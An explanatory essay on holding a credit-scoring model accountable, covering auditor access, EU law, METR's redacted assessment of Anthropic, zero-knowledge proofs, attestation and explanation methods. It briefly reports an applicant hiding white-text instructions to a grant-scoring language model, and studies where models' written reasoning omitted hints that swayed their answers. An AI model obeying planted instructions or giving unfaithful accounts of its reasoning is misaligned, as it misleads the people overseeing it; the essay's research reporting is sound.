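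The auditor can't learn why the threshold is 0.20 from the model's outputs or internals. She needs the committee's minutes or somebody who attended. Documents and staff can also reveal whether developers tested the model on its training data, which would make its results look better than they are. They can show what problems the lender's own tests found and what the lender did about them. However, the documents may not match the system in use. An auditor can check this by running past applications through the model and comparing the scores with the lender's logs. If she isn't allowed to see the model, cryptographic proofs offer another way to check.

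Companies object that giving auditors deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so auditors should still have to say which question they need the extra access to answer.

### Sufficient transparency in European law

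Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act uses "sufficiently" in much this sense. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The Act thus specifies a forum, the deployer, and a purpose. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance on particular groups of people. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally classed as high-risk, so a vendor would owe this information to our lender.

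Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems can require the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 74 lets supervisory authorities obtain training and test data, but they can demand source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other methods of checking have proved insufficient. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties on systems such as credit scoring were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

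In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what an applicant can demand under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (case C-203/22, summarised by the court in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to do. The Court of Justice answered that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Merely sending her the algorithm would not be enough.

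The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell a customer how much the result would have changed with different data. Our lender might tell an applicant that the model estimated her probability of default at 0.24, and that one fewer missed payment would have reduced it to 0.18, below the threshold. She could then check whether she had missed that payment.

The Court also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not deny access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake. The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to bring a case. Few people would go to court over a contract worth €10 a month, so a company that gives everybody poor explanations may rarely have to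 defend them.

### When only the assessor sees the evidence

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the nonprofit METR much deeper access than it gave the public. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, was examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from 12 August to 29 October with internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Its access was therefore mainly outside-the-box, which suited a question about the company's research rather than the behaviour of one model. For example, METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, which nobody could have discovered by testing the models after release.

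Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa reports that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One piece of evidence was a composite of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team's judgement therefore depended heavily on its other evidence.

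METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell roughly what evidence is missing, but not whether it supports a figure of 2 over one of 1.3.

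The access did let METR check one of Anthropic's public claims. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in a public risk report in August that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public version alone gave readers little basis for that conclusion.

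Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In Loi and Spielkamp's terms, this is indirect accountability by agreement. METR could publish criticism, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and METR could not penalise it for refusing.

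In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, requested the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons not to publish the report did not rule out sharing it confidentially with a parliamentary committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

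Byrne has the stronger argument as it stands. White's reasons concern what competitors would do with the information, and the committee isn't a competitor. Each additional recipient does make a leak more likely, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for restrictions on copying or a supervised reading, but that risk doesn't justify refusing access. The committee's task is to judge the risks to the country, and METR's summary may not be enough if the committee wants to test METR's reasoning.

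Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. How much the audits establish will still depend on what the auditors can see and how much of it they can report.

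### Who decides what is enough

The METR case illustrates a general objection to sufficient transparency. The organisation that holds the information usually decides what to release, so it can call any convenient amount sufficient. Under full transparency, anyone can point to a missing document as a violation. But if the lender may withhold whatever a forum doesn't need, it can call an embarrassing document unnecessary, and the forum can't judge that claim without seeing the document.

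One remedy is to let someone other than the company decide what can be withheld. For trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires companies to show the disputed material to an authority or court. Another is to let an assessor read the full text and comment on what the public version omits. METR received an unredacted copy in March, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the company's argument.

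Reviewing redactions can miss withheld evidence, because a writer can leave it out of a document from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a February risk report that had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report still relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a staff survey, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. There may have been good reasons to leave it out, but judging the report by its redactions would make it seem more open than it was.

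The assessor's judgement also needs checking. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra writes that outsiders will generally have to trust that assessors aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If assessors publish only verdicts, nobody can easily tell a rigorous verdict from a lenient one, and companies can choose the lenient one. She accepts that limited staff time and intellectual property make complete openness impossible.

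Her argument is strongest where there is no agreed method. She points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Comparing the lender's error rates across groups is much more routine. Once an auditor has fixed the groups and the definition of an error, another auditor with the same records should get the same numbers. The public can reasonably accept a short report on such a calculation if it knows the method and trusts that the auditor saw the right records. It needs to see much more of the evidence when the conclusion depends on the assessor's judgement.

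The objection therefore succeeds when the organisation chooses its assessor, limits the access and makes the final decision on redactions. It is weaker when an independent body can demand the disputed material and decide who sees it, though even that body can't obtain records the organisation never made. Cobbe and colleagues see a role for oversight bodies in defining what reviewability requires in practice, which would give the lender less control over what a future investigator will find.

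## Proving a property of a model without disclosing it

Some lenders will answer to forums that cannot demand to see a secret model, or that the lenders don't trust to protect one. Cryptographic methods let a lender prove certain facts about its model to anybody without revealing the model. These methods are the strongest test of the claim that accountability doesn't require disclosure, because the forum can verify the facts for itself and nobody outside the lender has to hold the secret. If a forum still needs something after checking such a proof, better cryptography won't provide it.

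### Commitments

The lender first uses a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope, so that it can't secretly replace its model later. The lender puts the model's weights and its threshold in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the result through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the random number. If a court later orders it to reveal the model, the lender hands over both, and the court runs the hash function again. If the lender has altered even one weight, the strings won't match.

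*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a commitment has to be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that the lender can't open it to different contents. The random number makes the commitment hiding. If the lender hashed only its threshold, a rival could hash 0.01, 0.02 and so on until one of the hashes matched. The commitment is binding because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

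The lender could still seal nonsense in the envelope, or destroy the file when a dispute starts. An overseer would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues note that the overseer could assume the worst, as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. They would rather have the lender prove from the start that the envelope contains what it should.

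### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the person trying to convince him whether he swapped them. Someone who can see the colours always answers correctly, while a bluffer has to guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 rounds. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

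Balan and colleagues list the properties that such a proof needs. It must be complete, so that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. It must be sound, so that a dishonest prover can't convince the verifier of a false statement, or in practice has only a negligible chance of doing so. The exchange must also reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how many current systems use polynomials for these proofs. A lender's software, for example, rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. It encodes all the intermediate results as a polynomial and commits to it. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a known equation at every point. If any step is wrong, the equation fails at almost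 every point, because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The verifier therefore only needs to check a few random points. With a polynomial of degree one million and some 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The software also masks the values with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. It usually derives the points from a hash of the commitment instead of waiting for a verifier to pick them, so the proof is a file that anyone can check months later.

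### The lender's proofs

In a scheme that Kroll and colleagues proposed, the lender publishes a commitment to its model before it takes any applications. When it refuses an applicant, it also commits to her features and to the decision, and attaches a proof that the committed model gives that decision when applied to those features. The lender gives her the keys to open these two commitments, so she can check that it used her real income and debts. Every applicant's proof refers to the same commitment to the model, so she can also tell that the lender used one model for everybody. She does not see the model's weights or anyone else's records.

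Suppose the regulator allows a difference of at most five percentage points between the approval rates of people born in the country and people born abroad. This is one fairness measure among several. The lender commits to its 1,000 test records and proves the model's decision on each, updating four hidden counters as it goes: the number of people in each group and the number approved in each. The final counts are 560 approved out of 660 people born in the country, and 280 out of 340 born abroad. The rates are 84.8 and 82.4 per cent, and the lender proves that the difference is below five points. The regulator learns that the model passed, but the weights and the individual records stay secret.

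The proof doesn't stop someone with enough exact scores from working out a simple model's weights. Rounding can also change decisions, because the proof covers a whole-number version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand, which could move a score from 0.1999 to 0.2001 and turn an approval into a refusal. The lender should therefore use the rounded version for its real decisions, or prove separately that the error is too small to matter.

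### Procedural regularity and the visa lottery

Procedural regularity, as Kroll and colleagues describe it, guarantees four things: the organisation used the same rule for every decision, it fixed the rule before it knew whom it would be deciding about, the rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision, and no interested party controlled any random choices. Fixing the rule early would stop a corrupt tax authority from choosing the people it wanted to audit and then writing a rule to select them.

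They apply this to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order and takes winners from the top. Some applicants suspect that the department picks favourites, and winners may face reprisals from people who think the winners secretly worked for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Publishing everything wouldn't end the suspicion, because the program takes fresh random numbers from the computer's operating system and nobody can repeat a run. It would also reveal who applied, which applicants don't want.

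Under the redesign, the department would publish a commitment to the program long before the draw, and another to the full set of entries. The program would compute all its random numbers from a single starting value, called a seed, so that an overseer could replay the draw. The seed could combine numbers from a public ceremony with numbers that applicants supply, which would prevent the department from choosing it. After the draw, the department would publish a proof that the committed program, run on the committed entries, produced the announced winners, so that a winner could show she won by chance.

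The proof would still be valid if the department had invented entries and given their winning places to its friends. Kroll and colleagues suggest preventing this with methods from secure electronic voting. A programming error could also go undetected, because the proof shows only that the department ran the program it committed to, so they would have an oversight body read the code to check that it follows the statute. The scheme therefore needs an inspector with access to the code, even though the lottery's rules are public law.

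### Later systems and their costs

A lender could commit to a model and still lie about the data used to train it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that addresses this. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then propose any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is much harder to prove than a single output because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves random choices. On three image datasets, the arithmetic that ZkAudit requires reduced the models' accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

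A dishonest lender could also test its model on records chosen to make it look fair, or show the auditor one model and use another on its customers. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) guards against both tricks by involving the customers. The lender first proves that its committed model is fair on its own test records. Then, when each applicant receives an answer, she sends the regulator a commitment to her application and that answer. Later the regulator draws, for instance, 3,800 answers at random from each group. The lender proves that each one matches the applicant's commitment and came from the certified model, and that the groups' approval rates across all applications are close enough.

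To understate the gap in approval rates by one percentage point, the lender would have to falsify at least half a per cent of the records in one of the groups. The chance that 3,800 random checks all miss those records is at most 0.995³⁸⁰⁰, or about 5 in a billion. If the lender understates the gap by only a quarter of a point, the chance of missing the false records is at most just under 1 per cent.

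Scaramuzza and colleagues study a case much like our lender's, in which a financial institution proves to an auditing company that its credit-risk scores come from an approved model. They tested their system, ZKMLOps, on small models and public data. The table lists the costs that the three research groups measured or estimated.

| System | Task | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Estimate where a film recommender ranks an item, to within 5 or 1 percentage points | $0.42 or $10.59 |
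| ZkAudit | Check about 1,000 training images for copyright or demographic make-up | $108 |
| ZkAudit | Train the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change | $8,456 |
| OATH | Certify a simple model on a test dataset | 10 to 157 seconds |
| OATH | Answer one customer | About 0.25 seconds |
| OATH | Audit the answers, checking 7,600 of them | About 5,000 seconds |
| ZKMLOps | Prove one output of a small model | 0.4 to 0.7 seconds |
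| ZKMLOps | Check that proof | 0.15 to 0.33 seconds |

For a lender with a simple model, the time a proof takes is no longer a serious objection. Proving one output takes roughly 100,000 times as long as computing it, but still less than a second. The methods are also improving quickly. Franzese and colleagues report that an earlier system took about four minutes to answer one query with a neural network of only 130 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) then proved the fairness of simple models 96 to 161 times as fast as OATH when both used the same underlying proof software.

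The ZkAudit figures are less informative about a real audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare their most expensive check with the average financial audit of a large American company, which costs $13 million, but financial auditors do much more than run one agreed calculation. The $108 demographic check used photographs of flowers, so it shows what the calculation costs but not how well it would detect a disparity among people. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and can't detect tampering with the training data that happened before the developer committed to it.

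Scaramuzza and colleagues write that proofs shift trust rather than eliminate it. Their own proofs cover the model the institution committed to, which may not be the one running in production. OATH narrows this gap, but it assumes that applicants tell the truth, that the lender hasn't invented any of them, and that the lender and the auditor aren't colluding. The regulator also learns how many applicants belong to each group. In 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no working system that linked proofs for every stage, from data collection to the final output.

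### Remote attestation

Zero-knowledge proofs are harder to produce for large language models. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that uses such a model to help score grant applications, and judges the proofs impractical for routine use at that size. Bicakci instead proposes using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that the computer's operator can't read. When the system starts, the processor hashes the software, the model, the scoring rubric and the prompt, then signs the result with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. An auditor elsewhere can compare the signed hash with a list of approved versions that the agency published earlier, a procedure called remote attestation.

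For each application, the system signs a timestamped record containing the hash of the submitted file, the hash of a cleaned copy, and the scores. The system cleans the copy because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in the document, for example in white text. If a rejected applicant appeals, the appeal board can check that the agency applied the declared rubric to the file she sent and that nobody altered the scores afterwards.

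Bicakci reports no measurements of overhead and recommends measuring it in each deployment. In older experiments that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, trusted hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computing. In return for this speed, the forum has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model or let someone forge the records. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved versions, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold it. Attestation doesn't show that the approved model is unbiased or that the rubric rewards good research.

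### When a check needs outside judgement

A computer can carry out all of these checks using the committed files, but other checks need a person or an experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that she is fit to work at heights. Her employer wants to verify this conclusion, but she shouldn't have to show the employer her records, and only a physician can judge whether they support it. Computer scientists call the physician an oracle, a source that answers questions the parties can't answer themselves.

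Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved that no method can verify every such claim in zero knowledge, even if the verifier may take much longer over the check than the original task took. In a simplified version of their argument, a drug company claims to have a molecule that passes every test in a set of laboratory tests, but wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. Its prospective partner can ask the laboratory about any molecule, but only by naming that molecule's structure.

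Suppose a procedure let the company convince the partner without revealing the molecule's structure. A cheat could choose a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed every test, and follow the honest company's procedure using the invented results. The partner would have to accept the claim if the molecule really had passed, and reject it if no molecule passes. The company's messages are the same in both cases, so the partner can only tell them apart by asking the laboratory about that molecule. To ask, the partner must know its structure, so the procedure must have revealed it.

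The theorem treats the oracle's answers as random, so the results for one molecule give no clue to those for another. It rules out a general method, but particular checks that depend on outside judgement may still be possible. It doesn't affect ZkAudit or OATH, whose audits are ordinary calculations. The theorem extends to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

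Digital signatures let the employer check the AI system's conclusion without questioning the physician, so it doesn't need the records. The physician signs each answer with a signature that anyone can verify but only she can produce. The AI system keeps the questions and answers secret and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a complete set of signed answers supporting its conclusion. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every check of this kind, given a standard assumption about hash functions. But the physician still sees the records, and the employer has to trust her to sign only genuine judgements and to keep her signing key safe.

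Our lender would face the same issue if its policy let a loan officer disregard missed payments caused by illness. It could prove that an officer had signed a finding about the applicant's letter without showing the letter to anyone else. However, the officer works for the lender, and his signature doesn't show that he read the letter carefully. A signed finding is much more useful when the signer is independent, but then an outsider again needs access to the confidential material.

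### What a proof leaves open

The lender's fairness proof was valid, but the regulator may have asked for proof of the wrong property. The overall error rate of 11 per cent could combine a rate of about 7 per cent for people born in the country with one of 20 per cent for those born abroad, and the approval counts are consistent with that split. If so, all 60 of the people born abroad whom the lender refused had repaid their loans, while 60 of the 100 people born in the country whom it refused had defaulted. Approval rates for the two groups would still differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

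OATH brings approval rates closer together by giving each group its own threshold, so the lender might refuse people born in the country at scores above 0.20 and immigrants only above 0.23. Some people would consider this a fair correction and others discrimination, and the proof is valid either way. Kroll and colleagues leave the choice of property to policymakers, and want fairness to remain open to review after decisions are made.

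The data can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. OATH's audit of real applicants would expose test records that didn't resemble those applicants, but it can't cover people who expected a refusal and so never applied. The lender also can't prove how often it wrongly refuses new applicants, so it has to use data on past borrowers, all of whom were approved under some earlier policy.

A proof also can't justify the decision or the choice of 0.20 as the threshold. A refused applicant could verify her proof and still not know which of her missed payments counted against her, so the proof alone wouldn't give her the explanation that the Court of Justice requires.

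The lender can therefore be held accountable on some narrow questions without publishing its model's weights, but it has to disclose a good deal else for its proofs to be useful. The regulator needs to know which property the lender proved, for which groups, within what limit and on whose records, and somebody has to defend those choices. If the defence is unconvincing, a court can order the lender to open its commitment and verify that the model it receives is the one the lender committed to.

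## Explainability: giving reasons for a decision

A refused applicant can have a valid proof that the lender applied its model correctly and still not know why it refused her. An explanation must give her reasons that she can understand and that are true of the model. Publishing the model doesn't provide those reasons. The research institute AI2 has released the data, code and weights of its OLMo language models, which Young describes as fully open in *Lie to Me* (2026). The smaller of the two he tested has about 7 billion weights. Someone reading one weight a second nonstop would need about 220 years to finish and still couldn't say why the model gave a particular answer.

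An American lender, by contrast, can give a clear reason while keeping its model secret. Under rules that date from 1976, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice might therefore list recent missed payments and high debts without revealing any of the model's weights. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed the regulation's test for discriminatory effects, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

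The lender first has to find out what the reasons were. It can use a model simple enough to read, search for a change that would have reversed the decision, or calculate how much each feature contributed.

### Models that people can read

Many lenders still use scorecards, which divide each characteristic into bands, assign points to each band and add up the applicant's points. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* that the reasons for a refusal follow directly from the sum. The points reflect how common each band is among past defaulters and repayers. If 20 per cent of defaulters but only 5 per cent of repayers had two or more recent missed payments, the ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the band's weight of evidence. Lenders then use logistic regression, a statistical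 procedure, to estimate how much each characteristic should count given the others in the model.

Bücker and colleagues built such a card with 16 variables from 10,459 records of American home equity credit. On their scale, 500 points means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 points doubles the odds. Our lender's threshold of 0.20, or odds of 4 to 1 that the applicant will repay, would fall at about 427 points. An applicant with 415 points could see that missed payments had lowered her score by 30 points and a short credit history by 5, and that she would have passed without the missed payments.

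She could also see choices the developers made by hand. In the home equity data, risk did not change steadily with the time since a borrower's last missed payment. The competition that supplied the data required a steady relationship, so Bücker and colleagues merged two bands to make it steady. A more complex model might contain a similar irregularity that nobody noticed.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a readable model provides its own explanation, which is always faithful to what it computes. She thinks "interpretable" means different things in different fields, but for records like the lender's it often means using few features, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Her best-known example is a set of three rules that predict whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and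 number of past crimes. The rules were as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system used by American courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. Software finds the smallest such change by altering the applicant's features and rerunning the model until it approves her. For our applicant, that change was one fewer missed payment. Anyone with access to the model can confirm that this change would have led to approval by running the model again, even if nobody understands how it works. The Court of Justice suggested something close to a counterfactual explanation in its 2025 ruling on automated credit assessment.

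There are usually many such changes. The same applicant might have passed with £4,000 more income or a smaller loan, and somebody has to decide how to compare a missed payment with £4,000 of income before the software can identify the smallest change. The lender should also exclude changes she can't make, such as becoming younger. The statement holds only if her other features and the model stay the same. If the lender retrains its model while she spends a year clearing her record, it may refuse her again.

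### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the features that produced it. The most common method uses Shapley values, which come from the mathematics of dividing a team's winnings among members who contribute jointly. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's predicted risk and the average.

Suppose the average risk is 0.20. The model predicts 0.30 from the applicant's income alone, 0.40 from her arrears (overdue payments) alone, and 0.60 from both. Income adds 0.10 if it is included first and 0.20 if it is included after arrears. The average of these two contributions, 0.15, is income's Shapley value. Arrears add 0.20 if they are included first and 0.30 if they are included second, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.40, the whole difference between the average risk of 0.20 and the prediction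 of 0.60.

For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain *i*, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only those. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that set. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each ordering has a weight of one half. Ten features have 3,628,800 orderings but only 1,024 different sets, so a computer can do the sum exactly. For larger models it usually estimates the answer from a sample.

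A model that expects ten features can't run on only one, so the explanation software has to fill in the others. SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method, fills them in from other people's records and averages the results. Baseline Shapley instead takes the missing values from a single reference applicant, and the choice of reference can change the reasons given. An applicant may fall furthest short on income when compared with one of the most creditworthy customers, but on arrears when compared with someone who barely passed.

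Shanklin and colleagues examined a baseline Shapley method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. The bank's illustration used a reference with favourable values on every feature, each at the 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the pass mark, because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of approval. Their preference seems right, though it can't be derived from the arithmetic. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also notes that contributions adding up exactly does not establish that the reference was appropriate.

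Shapley values can also leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between the first two features, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either her credit history or her credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

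Measuring the effect of changing each feature alone would fix this example but fail when either of two features is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing just one would then have no effect, so the method would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a notice should treat features that act together. The lender could avoid much of the problem by listing the most effective single correction next to the largest contributions.

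### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often apply several explanation methods to the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

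The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit records, which have 20 features. When they showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners, in 86 per cent of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

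Some of the disagreement between explanation methods is harmless, because they measure different things. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near one applicant, while SHAP compares her with other people. But an applicant who receives a list of reasons can't tell what it measures, and a lender with several lists can send her the one it prefers. Organisations can also produce deliberately misleading explanations. Even without any intent to mislead, LIME can give different explanations for almost identical inputs.

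Testing the explanations doesn't fully resolve the matter, because the tests disagree too. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's behavior. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either arrears or debts above some limit, and an applicant has both. The explanation "arrears" passes the sufficiency test because arrears alone lead to refusal, but it fails the comprehensiveness test because she would still be refused for her debts.

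Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that whoever chooses a test has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. For this applicant, the second test matters more. If she paid off her arrears because the lender gave them as the reason, she would have spent the money and still have no loan.

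### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

People often read an attribution as advice. If income contributed 0.10 to her risk, they infer that earning more should reduce it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a linear method bases each feature's contribution only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

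The risk attributed to a feature doesn't show how changing that feature would affect the prediction. Suppose two lenders' models use only income. Both give someone earning £30,000 a risk of 0.30, and both average 0.20 over all applicants. A complete method, in which attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, must attribute 0.10 to income in each case. But around £30,000, risk could fall as income rises in the first model and increase in the second. The applicant would get the same explanation from both lenders, though a small pay rise would lower her risk only under the first model.

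Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. For any two patterns of behaviour near an applicant, there are two models, one showing each pattern, that receive the same attribution. If someone uses only the attribution to judge whether a model's predicted risk rises or falls with income, her lowest accuracy on any rising model and her lowest accuracy on any falling model can't add up to more than 100 per cent. She could reach the same total by tossing a coin.

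The theorem requires models flexible enough to change direction away from the applicant, as neural networks of moderate size can. It doesn't apply to linear models, so a lender with a simple scorecard can safely use attributions. It also concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues found little evidence of this. In a family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign in a quarter to a half of cases. For neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether a small change in it mattered. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the applicant sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images.

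Their remedy is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. The lender could raise the applicant's income in steps of £1,000 and record the risk each time, which amounts to looking for a counterfactual. An attribution still correctly shows how the gap between her risk and the average divides among her features, but it shows only that, and is a poor basis for telling her what to do next.

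### Reasons that language models give

A lender could instead have a language model read the application and write out its reasons. These reasons would be easy to understand, but the model generates them like any other text, so they may not describe what influenced the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that didn't.

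Researchers often test for incompleteness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Young describes an earlier study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

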